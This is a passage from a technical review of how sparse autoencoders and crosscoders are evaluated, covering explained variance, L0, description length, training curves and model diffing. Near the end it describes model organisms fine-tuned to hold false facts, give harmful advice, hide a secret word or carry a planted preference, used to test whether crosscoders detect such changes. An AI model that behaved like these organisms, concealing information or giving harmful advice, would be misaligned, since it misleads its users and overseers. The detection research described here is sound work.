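Comparing two curves at the same L0 shows which design has the smaller error, and comparing them at the same error shows which needs fewer active latents. If the curves cross, the better design depends on the L0 the reader intends to use. The slope shows how much another active latent reduces the error. He and colleagues found that raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 had only a limited effect on explained variance, averaged over layers, but generally preserved more of the language model's performance. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that extra latents are useless.

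These plots become hard to read when five or six curves lie close together. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* suggests plotting the damage to the language model's predictions against sparsity and fitting a Hill curve, a formula from biology that starts at zero and levels off. One or two fitted parameters then summarise the whole frontier. A simpler suggestion in the discussion was to put both L0 and MSE on logarithmic axes. Equal proportional changes then cover equal distances, so a drop in FVU from 0.02 to 0.01 is as visible as a drop from 0.2 to 0.1.

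The points on a curve usually come from separately trained SAEs, so the latents at an L0 of 32 may not resemble those at an L0 of 128. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trained a single SAE to work at every L0 up to 128 on Gemma 2 2B. This SAE's FVU matched or beat those of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained separately for particular sparsity levels. With such an SAE, moving along the curve changes the number of active latents but not the dictionary.

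### What L0 leaves out

L0 does not depend on the total number of latents in the SAE. The three TopK SAEs with MSEs of 3.11, 2.63 and 2.35 all used 20 latents per token, so their errors differ because their dictionaries have different widths. A fair plot against L0 therefore holds the width fixed or shows a separate line for each width.

Readers can easily underestimate the effect of dictionary width if they look only at explained variance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that describe individual pixels of the Earth's surface. At an L0 of 16, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 latents changed explained variance by less than 0.01, and the paper concludes that quality depends mainly on L0. But these SAEs left only about 2.7% of the variance unexplained, so a change of just under 0.01 could be about a third of the remaining error.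 Learning the decoder directions mattered much more, since a baseline with a frozen decoder left 22% of the variance unexplained at the same L0.

L0 also does not measure how precise the active values need to be. Each active latent counts once, whether its value has to be accurate to several digits or it is enough to know that the latent is on.

Finally, L0 is an average over tokens. One SAE could activate 50 latents on every token, and another could activate 100 on half the tokens and none on the rest. Both have an L0 of 50, but the second outputs only its decoder bias for half of the tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) therefore reports the share of inputs that activate no latents separately from L0. It also reports the share of latents that have not fired in the last ten million token occurrences, because an SAE can have a normal L0 and still have many dead latents. For the SAEs it selected,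 every validation input activated at least one latent, and fewer than 0.025% of latents were inactive.

### Counting bits instead of latents

Description length combines several of these omissions in one number. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For every token, the sender has to transmit which latents are active and what their values are. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each value, the message needs at most about

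L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

because log₂ D bits are enough to pick out one latent. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

A dictionary at the other extreme has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so it needs only one active latent. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so log₂ D is 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999, and the formula gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains 93% of the variance.

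The formula can be applied to four SAEs that Delisle and Tan evaluated on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, again with 7 bits per value:

| Latents in dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 42.0 | 0.755 | 882 |
| 65,536 | 38.0 | 0.787 | 874 |
| 16,384 | 81.5 | 0.794 | 1,712 |
| 65,536 | 73.6 | 0.823 | 1,693 |

Quadrupling the dictionary adds only 2 bits per active latent. At about 880 bits, the wider SAE explains more variance than the narrow one, and its explained variance is within 0.007 of that of the narrow SAE that uses nearly twice as many bits. But the comparison favours wide dictionaries because the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by arguing that the decoder is sent only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per token. That argument fails for a dictionary that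 has to grow with the data, such as one with an entry for every text.

Their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared SAEs of different widths and L0 values that all had the same test MSE, and therefore the same explained variance. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits, while narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing the SAE with the lowest L0 would have selected one whose latents were near-copies of whole digits.

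L0 and description length can disagree about which SAE is better. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an L0 of 0.2. An SAE with separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" reconstructs the activations equally well and has a lower L0, at 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19. But with the best possible code for each latent's on–off pattern, the three-latent SAE needs 0.95 bits per token, while the two-latent SAE needs 0.94. If A and B occurred together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent SAE would need only 0.69 bits. The three-latent SAE has the lower L0 in both cases, but it has the shorter description length only when the combination is common.

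*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a fuller measure of description length. It adds up the bits needed to specify which units are active, their values, the remaining error, and the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits divided by the number of tokens. The paper compares ordinary SAEs with models whose latents come in blocks that switch on together. Explained variance could not show which model was best because it rose with the width of the dictionary, the number of active blocks and the size of the blocks. Description length also reflects that blocks reduce the bits needed to specify what is active. Choosing 40 latents out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits, but choosing 10 blocks of four out of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 for the same number of active latents. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

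To decide how much error to allow, the paper rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested simple classifiers on them. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until explained variance fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These thresholds help show which part of a curve matters, but they may not transfer directly to SAEs, whose errors could be concentrated in directions that a task depends on.

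### Replacing each activation with a cluster centre

The clustering in Heimersheim's experiment is a stronger baseline than always predicting the mean, which is very weak. It uses k-means, which chooses a fixed number of centres so that the squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre is small on average. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) show in *SplInterp* that SAEs generalise k-means, because a clustering is an autoencoder that uses the centres as its decoder directions and turns on exactly one latent, always with the value 1, so its L0 is 1.

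Heimersheim asked whether high explained variance is evidence for superposition. SAEs can summarise the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's activations with about 100 latents, which might mean that the activations are sums of a few features. But the activations might instead fall into groups of similar vectors. In that case clustering should do about as well as an SAE, even though it doesn't represent activations as sums.

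The first results seemed to support the second explanation. Heimersheim reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen then pointed out the missing mean and, more seriously, the mismatch between pooled clustering scores and per-token SAE scores. Heimersheim withdrew the claim and recalculated everything with the pooled, centred formula:

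| Layer of Pythia-70M | 4,096 centres | 16,384 centres |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.751 |

Clustering now explained about as much variance as the simplest SAEs in the comparison and clearly less than the better ones, which often explained more than 90%. On a logarithmic plot, the clusterings and the SAEs lay roughly on one line, as if clustering were the sparsest end of the same trade-off. Heimersheim concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs. The experiment was small, and Heimersheim suspected that the SAEs, with at most 16,384 latents, were weak examples.

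Even with the corrected figures, the same score means different things at different layers. An SAE that explains 86% of the variance at layer 3 does no better than clustering with 4,096 fixed vectors, while an SAE with the same score at layer 4 would have half the error of the clustering. Reporting a clustering score for each layer would make comparisons between layers more informative, and would require one extra calculation per layer.

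Choosing one of 4,096 centres takes only 12 bits. If the coordinates of a 512-dimensional vector were independent and normally distributed with equal variances, information theory would limit any set of 4,096 centres to explaining about 3% of the variance. Clustering explains far more of the variance in real activations, so they must vary mostly along a few directions, form tight groups, or both. Heimersheim also tried random data and tentatively got 70–85%, but warned that the code was unchecked. If that result is right, the random data must also have varied mostly along a few directions, and clustering would then score well even without any groups to find.

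Using more numbers per token closes the rest of the gap. Keeping each activation's exact position along its 100 main directions of variation, and clustering what remained, raised the score at layer 4 from 0.720 to 0.860. Budd and colleagues show that if an autoencoder can use separate directions in each region of the activation space, the most accurate choice is the region's own principal components, added to its mean. In a test on 100 points in three clusters, this method had a lower MSE than a TopK SAE, which had a lower MSE than plain clustering. But the first number in one region's code is then unrelated in meaning to the first number in another's. An SAE gives up some accuracy to use the same latents in every region, and explained variance measures only the accuracy.

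## What explained variance shows during training

Researchers often watch explained variance during training to judge whether a run is working and when to stop it. The curve typically starts at or below zero, rises quickly, and then climbs so slowly that it looks flat for most of the run. Scores from different checkpoints (saved copies of the SAE) are comparable if they are computed on the same held-out activations, because the variance in the denominator is then constant. A score computed on each training batch also changes with that batch's variance, which a single outlier token can greatly affect.

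### From below zero to the plateau

Before training, the reconstructions may be unrelated to the activations. The average squared error is then the variance of the activations, plus the variance of the reconstructions, plus the squared distance between the two means. The denominator contains only the first term, so the score cannot be above zero. An SAE that returns zero for every token scores below zero if the activations have a non-zero mean. At the two layers in Heimersheim's experiment, such an SAE would score about −0.29 and −0.43. Setting the decoder bias to the mean activation before training removes this deficit.

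Some SAEs start training with explained variance above zero. If the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, as in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues, a single active latent with a direction of length 1 returns the part of the activation that lies along that direction, which is always at least as good as returning zero. But several overlapping latents can overshoot. For example, three latents that all have the direction (1, 0) turn the activation (3, 1) into (9, 0), which has a squared error of 37, while returning zero would have a squared error of 10.

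A linear autoencoder, which has no nonlinearity and no sparsity penalty, helps explain the fast rise and the plateau. Take one principal component of the centred activations, with variance λ. The encoder multiplies the coordinate along it by e and the decoder multiplies the result by f, so the autoencoder reproduces a share a = ef of the coordinate. Half the average squared error is

½λ(1 − ef)²

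Gradient descent changes e at the rate λf(1 − ef) and f at the rate λe(1 − ef). If e and f start out equal, a grows at the rate

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a)

The variance λ of a direction multiplies the speed at which it is learned. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) derives the same result for the full matrices, where the covariance matrix of the inputs multiplies both gradients. A direction that starts from a small share a₀ reaches a share of one half after a time of ln((1 − a₀)/a₀)/(2λ), so with ten times the variance it takes a tenth of the time.

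Suppose three directions have variances of 90, 9 and 1, and a starts at 0.001 for each. If a reaches one half at time 1 for the first direction, it does so at time 10 for the second and time 90 for the third. The explained variance is about 0.90 at time 2, 0.99 at time 20 and 1.00 at time 180. Almost 90% of the training time therefore goes to the third direction, which adds only 0.01 to the explained variance.

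*The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) found the same order of learning in nonlinear autoencoders with fewer hidden units than inputs. In a simulation with three hidden units and 1,000 input dimensions, the error fell in sudden steps with plateaus between them. The error at each plateau matched the error from keeping only the first few principal components. The steps are clearly visible only when the components' variances are far apart, so data with many similar variances gives a smooth curve.

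Unlike these models, SAEs have more latents than input dimensions, activate only a few at a time, and usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient and so weakens the link between variance and learning speed. But common, strong features still affect the loss more than rare or weak ones. A feature that is present with strength s on a share p of tokens, and absent otherwise, contributes p(1 − p)s² to the variance. At equal strength, a feature on 10% of tokens contributes about 900 times as much as one on 0.01% of tokens. An SAE can therefore reach most of its final score while it is still learning rare features. Where one direction holds nearly all the variance, as in some layers that Delisle and Tan studied, learning that direction is enough for a score close to 1.

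Differences in timing also complicate comparisons early in training. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders on the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, and compared 12 runs with the same architecture and learning rate but different initial weights, data orders and batch sizes. The runs reached similar plateaus and differed mainly in when they moved from one to the next. Two SAEs may therefore have different scores at an early checkpoint only because one improved sooner.

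### The effect of learning-rate decay

The curve can also rise again near the end, when the learning rate falls. Chanin lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of each run, as did Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

Each training step uses a small batch, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. At a constant learning rate, this noise keeps pushing the weights away from their best values. For one weight w with loss ½h(w − w\*)², a small learning rate η and gradient noise with variance s², the average excess loss settles at about ηs²/4, so halving the learning rate halves the excess loss.

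Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 on the plateau, and 0.02 of this comes from the noise. Lowering the learning rate towards zero would raise the explained variance from 0.80 to almost 0.82, even if the SAE learned no new features. A checkpoint from before the decay therefore scores lower than the SAE could with the same data, so comparing it with a finished SAE is unfair.

### Reading L0 beside the score

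With a sparsity penalty, explained variance can fall while training is working as intended. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 and the penalty is 0.1 per active latent. An SAE with 60 active latents and an error of 12 has a total loss of 18. If it later has 40 active latents and an error of 13, its loss has fallen to 17 and its explained variance has fallen from 0.88 to 0.87. Such a drop is especially likely early in training if the penalty starts small. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, phased in theirs over the first 5,000 steps.

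L0 can rise or fall later in training. Ghosh and colleagues trained separate SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B. For a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents and their weakest penalty, L0 was 1,400 after 5 million tokens and 1,290 after 500 million. With about 65,000 latents and a stronger penalty, L0 rose from 304 to 378. Some of the larger SAE's improvement in reconstruction may therefore come from using more latents per token.

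TopK removes this problem by fixing the number of active latents, as long as k stays constant. Some training programs start with a larger k and reduce it to the target, which can cause an early dip in explained variance. Ghosh and colleagues finished reducing k within the first 1% of steps.

BatchTopK SAEs use a fixed threshold outside training, so their L0 can differ from the training target. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 16,384 latents, a target L0 of 80 and randomly sampled training activations had an L0 between 79.7 and 80.6 at every data budget. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with the same settings had an L0 of 143 after 5 million tokens and 125 after 500 million. Researchers should therefore measure L0 on the activations they use to compute explained variance instead of relying on the training target.

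The size of the activations matters for the same reason. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies language models trained on their own output, gives the example of a normally distributed value with mean zero and a fixed firing threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations from zero, the value's magnitude exceeds it 4.6% of the time. Doubling the scale of the values raises this to 32%.

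This may have affected one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues. They trained some SAEs on randomly chosen activations and others on activations chosen to be far apart. The spread-out activations had norms 29% larger on average at the smallest budget. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE with a target of 80 latents per token had a loss recovered of 0.979 when trained on random activations and 0.951 when trained on spread-out ones. But the second SAE activated only 51 latents per token in the evaluation, while the first activated 80. A threshold learned from large activations is probably too high for ordinary ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop in loss recovered comes from worse features and how much from using fewer of them.

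### Faults that show up in the curve

Divergence is the easiest fault to see, because explained variance has no lower limit. If the learning rate is too high, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the score falls far below zero or stops being a valid number. In the linear example, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 1/λ for the direction with the most variance. That direction limits the learning rate for all the others, which is another reason directions with little variance take so long to learn.

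A mistake in the input scale can be harder to recognise. Suppose an SAE trains on rescaled activations, but the evaluation compares its output with the original ones. If the reconstructions are perfect except that they are scaled by a factor of c, and the mean is zero, the score is 1 − (1 − c)². The score is suspiciously low for c = 3 (−3) and c = 2 (0), but for c = 0.5 it is 0.75, which could be mistaken for an ordinary result. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) also reports the ratio of the reconstructions' norms to the activations' norms, which would reveal the mistake because it would equal c instead of 1.

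Explained variance can level off too low when many latents are dead. The most useful sign of this is that a wider dictionary doesn't improve it. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the activations of a weather-forecasting network and tracked the share of live latents during training. SAEs with a smaller k took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all. For these sparser SAEs, the number of latents had no measurable effect on validation loss. The paper suggests that dead latents may be the reason, since an SAE with twice as many latents gains little if the extra ones never activate.

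Dead latents can cause a low plateau, but so can a small k or activations that are hard to reconstruct. Counting the live latents shows whether dead latents are the cause. The count is also needed to interpret other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues first found that ReLU SAEs had little feature absorption, where a latent for a general feature fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all the designs. They believe the first result looked good because many latents were dead.

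### How steadily the score separates SAEs

Chanin's audit of SAEBench (May 2026) tested how well the benchmark's metrics distinguish SAEs during training. All the SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first group contained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, with k set to 50 or 100. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the activation without the rest. Each of the four SAEs was trained on 1.5 billion tokens and had 28 checkpoints, including one from before training.

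For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation of one SAE's score around its smooth trend. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for both MSE and explained variance. Outside the reconstruction group, the highest ratio was 6.6, for sae-probes, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognise concepts from a few latents. Automated interpretability, in which one language model describes latents and another tests the descriptions, reached only 1.8.

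The tie is expected because explained variance on fixed activations is only MSE on a different scale. Explained variance is therefore as steady as MSE, but it adds no independent evidence.

The second group, a harder test, consisted of 12 Matryoshka runs of 300 million tokens each, with three random seeds for each of four variants. The variants differed only in how many nested parts the training step sampled, from one to four. Chanin split the variation in each metric into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes between checkpoints. Differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation for only seven of the 34 metrics, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand trials.

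Explained variance is one of the seven:

| Metric | Share of variation between variants |
|---|---|
| Share of live latents | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.40 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 |
| MSE | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.25 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 |

RAVEL tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. Chanin counts the first four as reconstruction metrics, although the share of live latents does not measure reconstruction, and the other three are closely related. Almost none of the variation in explained variance came from differences between seeds. The rest came from changes between checkpoints, some of which were real improvement, so 0.39 probably understates how clearly explained variance separates the variants.

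The two measures of damage to the language model's predictions had shares of 16% and 12%, below the 20% level. A difference in explained variance can therefore be perfectly repeatable without clearly affecting the model's predictions.

A ranking can also be the same in every seed and still be wrong. In all three seeds, the variant with one nested part had the highest explained variance, but the variant with two parts scored highest on sae-probes with five latents. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than other designs but best on five of eight metrics. Two of those metrics are spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which test whether removing selected latents affects only the intended concept. Chanin advises against using either, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than the count of five suggests.

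Chanin rejects these two metrics partly because they often fell during training. This reasoning assumes that a trained SAE should be better than an untrained one, which is reasonable for SAEs as a whole but less safe for individual properties. For example, Karvonen and colleagues report that feature absorption grows with training time. Chanin's stronger evidence against spurious correlation removal comes from artificial data with known features, where an SAE with exactly the right features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

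### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

Ghosh and colleagues (October 2026) studied how much data an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million. Their reconstruction metric is loss recovered, and they do not report explained variance. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 80 on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after both 25 million and 50 million, and 0.987 for the reference.

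The SAE with 5 million training tokens left 0.021 of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the reference's 0.013, so the gap is larger than it looks. Explained variance may have followed a similar curve, but we can't tell from these numbers because it weights errors differently from loss recovered.

To compare the latents, the researchers paired each one with a latent in the reference SAE so as to make the total cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A strict match required both pairings to choose the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share of latents with a strict match rose steeply with the amount of data:

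| Model and design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The latents after 5 million tokens were somewhat related to those in the reference. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents. But this is a weak test. In one ReLU example with moderate similarity, the latent in the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

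The study has no second reference trained on 500 million tokens with another seed, so it is hard to say how far 29% is from the best achievable result. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their latents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ghosh and colleagues' runs probably started from the same random weights, which would make matches more likely. Two of the three example pairs they list have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

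The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper reports that the number of training steps was the same for every budget, but also that each selected activation was used only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps, while 500 million last about 244,000. The SAEs with less data may therefore also have trained for far fewer steps. Either way, someone watching only loss recovered would have seen almost no change between 25 and 50 million tokens, while the share of strict matches rose from 17% to 29%.

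### What a plateau justifies

A flat curve is a good reason to stop training if the aim is a close reconstruction and the learning rate has already decayed. More training with the same width and L0 will probably bring little improvement soon. The SAE may still not have reached its lowest possible error, since the error of Refinetti and Goldt's autoencoders fell further after long plateaus. A wider dictionary or fewer dead latents might also raise the score, so a flat curve does not show that the activations themselves set the limit.

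Other properties can keep changing, and some get worse. Karvonen and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to reach a plateau varied greatly between metrics. In the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the absorption score was 0.098 worse on average after 500 million tokens than after 5 million, although loss recovered was slightly better. The difference in absorption for BatchTopK SAEs was smaller and could have been due to chance.

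Choosing the checkpoint or design with the lowest error can favour the wrong features. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs data with two hidden directions. The first has extra variance. The second has no more variance than the surrounding noise, but its strength depends on that of the first, although the two strengths are uncorrelated. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit finds only the first direction, while a suitable nonlinear one finds both but has a higher error on new data. This deliberately simple model proves that low error can conflict with finding the right features, but it doesn't show how often this happens in SAEs.

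Someone who plans to interpret individual latents therefore needs a test other than explained variance before stopping training. One option is to match the latents of two late checkpoints, as Ghosh and colleagues did. If many directions are still changing, the dictionary has not settled, even if explained variance has levelled off. If they have stopped changing, a second run with another seed can show whether the same latents reappear.

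## Explained variance in crosscoders

A crosscoder reconstructs several activations for each token, so each token has several errors. Reporting a single explained variance requires combining these errors, and the result depends heavily on how they are combined. Comparing two models raises another problem, because a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well and still miss everything that distinguishes the models.

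### Three ways to combine the targets

Call each layer or model that the crosscoder reconstructs a target. If x is the activation of model A on some token and y is the activation of model B, the reconstruction part of the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖²

averaged over tokens. Suppose A's activations have a variance of 100 and the crosscoder leaves 5% of it unexplained, while B's have a variance of 1 and the crosscoder leaves 60% unexplained. The errors are then 5 and 0.6.

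| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 1 − 5/100 | 95% |
| Model B alone | 1 − 0.6/1 | 40% |
| Mean of the two | (95% + 40%)/2 | 67.5% |
| Concatenated | 1 − (5 + 0.6)/(100 + 1) | 94.5% |

The concatenated score treats x and y as one vector, so it adds up the errors and the variances before dividing. This weights each target by its variance, which gives A 99% of the weight here. If the crosscoder always returned B's mean activation for B, the concatenated score would fall only from 94.5% to 94.1%.

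Like the pooled score of an SAE, the concatenated score rises whenever the reconstruction loss falls, but the loss has the same imbalance between A and B. Reconstructing B perfectly would lower the loss by 0.6, the same amount as cutting A's unexplained share from 5% to 4.4%. The mean of the separate scores weights the targets equally, but at 67.5% it is far from either model's score, and two models at 67.5% each would have the same mean. Only the separate scores show that the crosscoder works for A and largely fails for B.

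When a crosscoder has more targets, a single overall score can hide more variation between them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained one crosscoder on 17 points inside a small story-writing model, before and after its attention and MLP blocks. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, only twice the dimension of a single residual-stream activation. Loss recovered fell with depth, from above 0.9 on average in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

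*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained crosscoders on snapshots of one language model during its training and measured separately how much the reconstructions raised each snapshot's cross-entropy loss. For Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, the increases were 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54. The earliest snapshot already predicted text poorly, so reconstruction errors had less room to raise its loss, and its small increase doesn't show that the crosscoder reconstructed it best. Reporting explained variance for each snapshot would help to settle this, since it compares the error with the snapshot's own activations.

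### Normalising each target

A common remedy is to divide each target by the square root of its variance before training, which gives every target a variance of 1. The errors in the example become 0.05 and 0.6, and the concatenated score becomes 1 − 0.65/2, or 67.5%, the same as the mean of the separate scores. The separate scores stay at 95% and 40%.

But training on the rescaled targets would produce a different crosscoder. B now accounts for 0.6 of the total error of 0.65, so improving B reduces the loss far more than before. Equal weight is a reasonable default for comparing two models, but if one target is much harder to reconstruct sparsely, the crosscoder may use many latents on it for little gain.

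Some common normalisations do not equalise the variance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models of different designs and scaled each model's activations to the same median norm. Outlier tokens barely change the median but can greatly increase the variance. If one token in 100 has a norm ten times the median and the rest have the median norm, the average squared norm is 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times the squared median, about twice that of a model without outliers. With mean activations near zero, the model with outliers would have about two thirds of the weight in a concatenated score.

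This case is realistic because Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen with norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token. They excluded any activation with a norm more than twice its batch's median from the training loss. Their definition of explained variance doesn't specify whether it excludes the same activations or how it combines the two models.

### What L0 means when targets share latents

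L0 counts an active latent once per token, however many targets it helps to reconstruct. Suppose a crosscoder for models A and B has an L0 of 200. On an average token, 150 active latents help to reconstruct both models, 30 only A and 20 only B. The crosscoder then reconstructs A from 180 latents and B from 170, although a paper would report 200.

Explained variance is hard to compare directly between crosscoders and ordinary SAEs. Two SAEs with 100 active latents each use 200 values per token to describe two models' activations, while a crosscoder with an L0 of 100 has to describe both with 100. The crosscoder needs no more latents than one SAE if the models are identical, but as many as both SAEs together if they have nothing in common. If a crosscoder explains less variance than an SAE at the same L0, the cause may therefore be differences between the models rather than poor training.

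The sparsity penalty also has to combine the targets. The original penalty sums the lengths of each latent's decoder directions. An alternative uses their joint length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. For a latent with two directions of length 1, the sum is 2 and the joint length is about 1.41, so the same λ penalises shared latents less under the joint penalty. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders with both penalties on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. With λ at 0.003, L0 was 620 under the summed penalty and 1,004 under the joint one.

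The choice of penalty also affects which latents appear to belong to one target only. If a latent has a direction of length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, shrinking the second direction to zero lowers the summed length by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so only the summed penalty pushes that direction strongly toward zero. Delisle and Tan called a latent exclusive if one target had more than 90% of the summed length. They found no exclusive latents with the joint penalty or with TopK. Under the summed penalty, the number depended strongly on sparsity. At an L0 of 2,708, 7% of latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 21% to layer 16. At an L0 of 63, the shares were 0.02% and 1%. A count of exclusive latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalty and the L0.

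### Explaining both models but not their difference

Many researchers train crosscoders to find what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) changed in a model. High explained variance for both the original and fine-tuned models is weak evidence that a crosscoder has found those changes.

Let A be the original model and B the fine-tuned one, and suppose that

y = x + δ

where the change δ is uncorrelated with x and has 2% of its variance. If A's variance is 100, the variance of δ is 2 and B's is 102. Now take a crosscoder that reconstructs A perfectly and returns the same reconstruction for B. It scores 100% on A and 1 − 2/102, or 98%, on B. The concatenated score is 99%. But the crosscoder predicts no difference between the models on any token, so it explains none of the change.

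A direct measure is the explained variance of the difference:

1 − Σ‖δ − δ̂‖² / Σ‖δ − δ̄‖²

Here δ̂ = ŷ − x̂ is the difference between the two reconstructions, and δ̄ is the average change. The crosscoder in the example scores zero. A crosscoder that modelled the change perfectly would score 100%, but it would raise B's ordinary score by only two percentage points and the concatenated score by one.

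Real crosscoders leave much larger errors, and then the ordinary scores constrain the difference score even less. The error in the difference is the difference between the two errors, e = x − x̂ and f = y − ŷ, so its squared length is

‖f − e‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖f‖² − 2e·f

Suppose the crosscoder has an average squared error of 20 on each model and so explains about 80% of the variance in both. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the error in the difference is 40, and the score for the difference is 1 − 40/2, or −19. If the two errors are the same vector on every token, they cancel, and the score is 100%. In this example, the score is positive only if the correlation between the errors is above 0.95. A crosscoder that explains about 80% of the variance in each model may therefore reconstruct the difference between them perfectly, or do far worse than predicting no change.

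The original model's activations are also a strong baseline. Using x as the prediction of y would explain 98% of the variance on B, well above a crosscoder at 80%. So for a lightly fine-tuned model, the 80% measures how well the crosscoder compresses what the two models have in common.

The difference score ignores any change that is the same on every token, because such a change has no variance, so researchers need to compare the models' mean activations separately. The score also requires subtracting one model's activations from the other's. Two unrelated models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if the numbers match, the same direction may mean different things in each model. For such models, one could first fit a linear map from A's activations to B's, then measure how much of the variance left unexplained by the map the crosscoder explains.

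### Delta-Crosscoder

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective to address this problem. They argue that an ordinary crosscoder captures the effects of narrow fine-tuning poorly because these effects are rare and contribute little to the total error. Since only a limited number of latents can be active per token, training favors those that reconstruct common, shared features.

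Their design makes three main changes:

- It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and leaves the rest for what differs between the models. The shared latents have a larger budget of active latents.
- It adds a delta loss, the squared error in predicting δ from the non-shared latents alone.
- It adds training texts in which the two models are likely to differ. The researchers gave 100,000 prompts to the original model and another 100,000 to the fine-tuned one, then ran both models on every prompt and response.

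They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known behaviour. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, one had learned to hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The baselines were BatchTopK crosscoders with k set to 200 or 400, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents, whose decoder directions are the same for both models. The paper lists explained variance for eight of the organisms:

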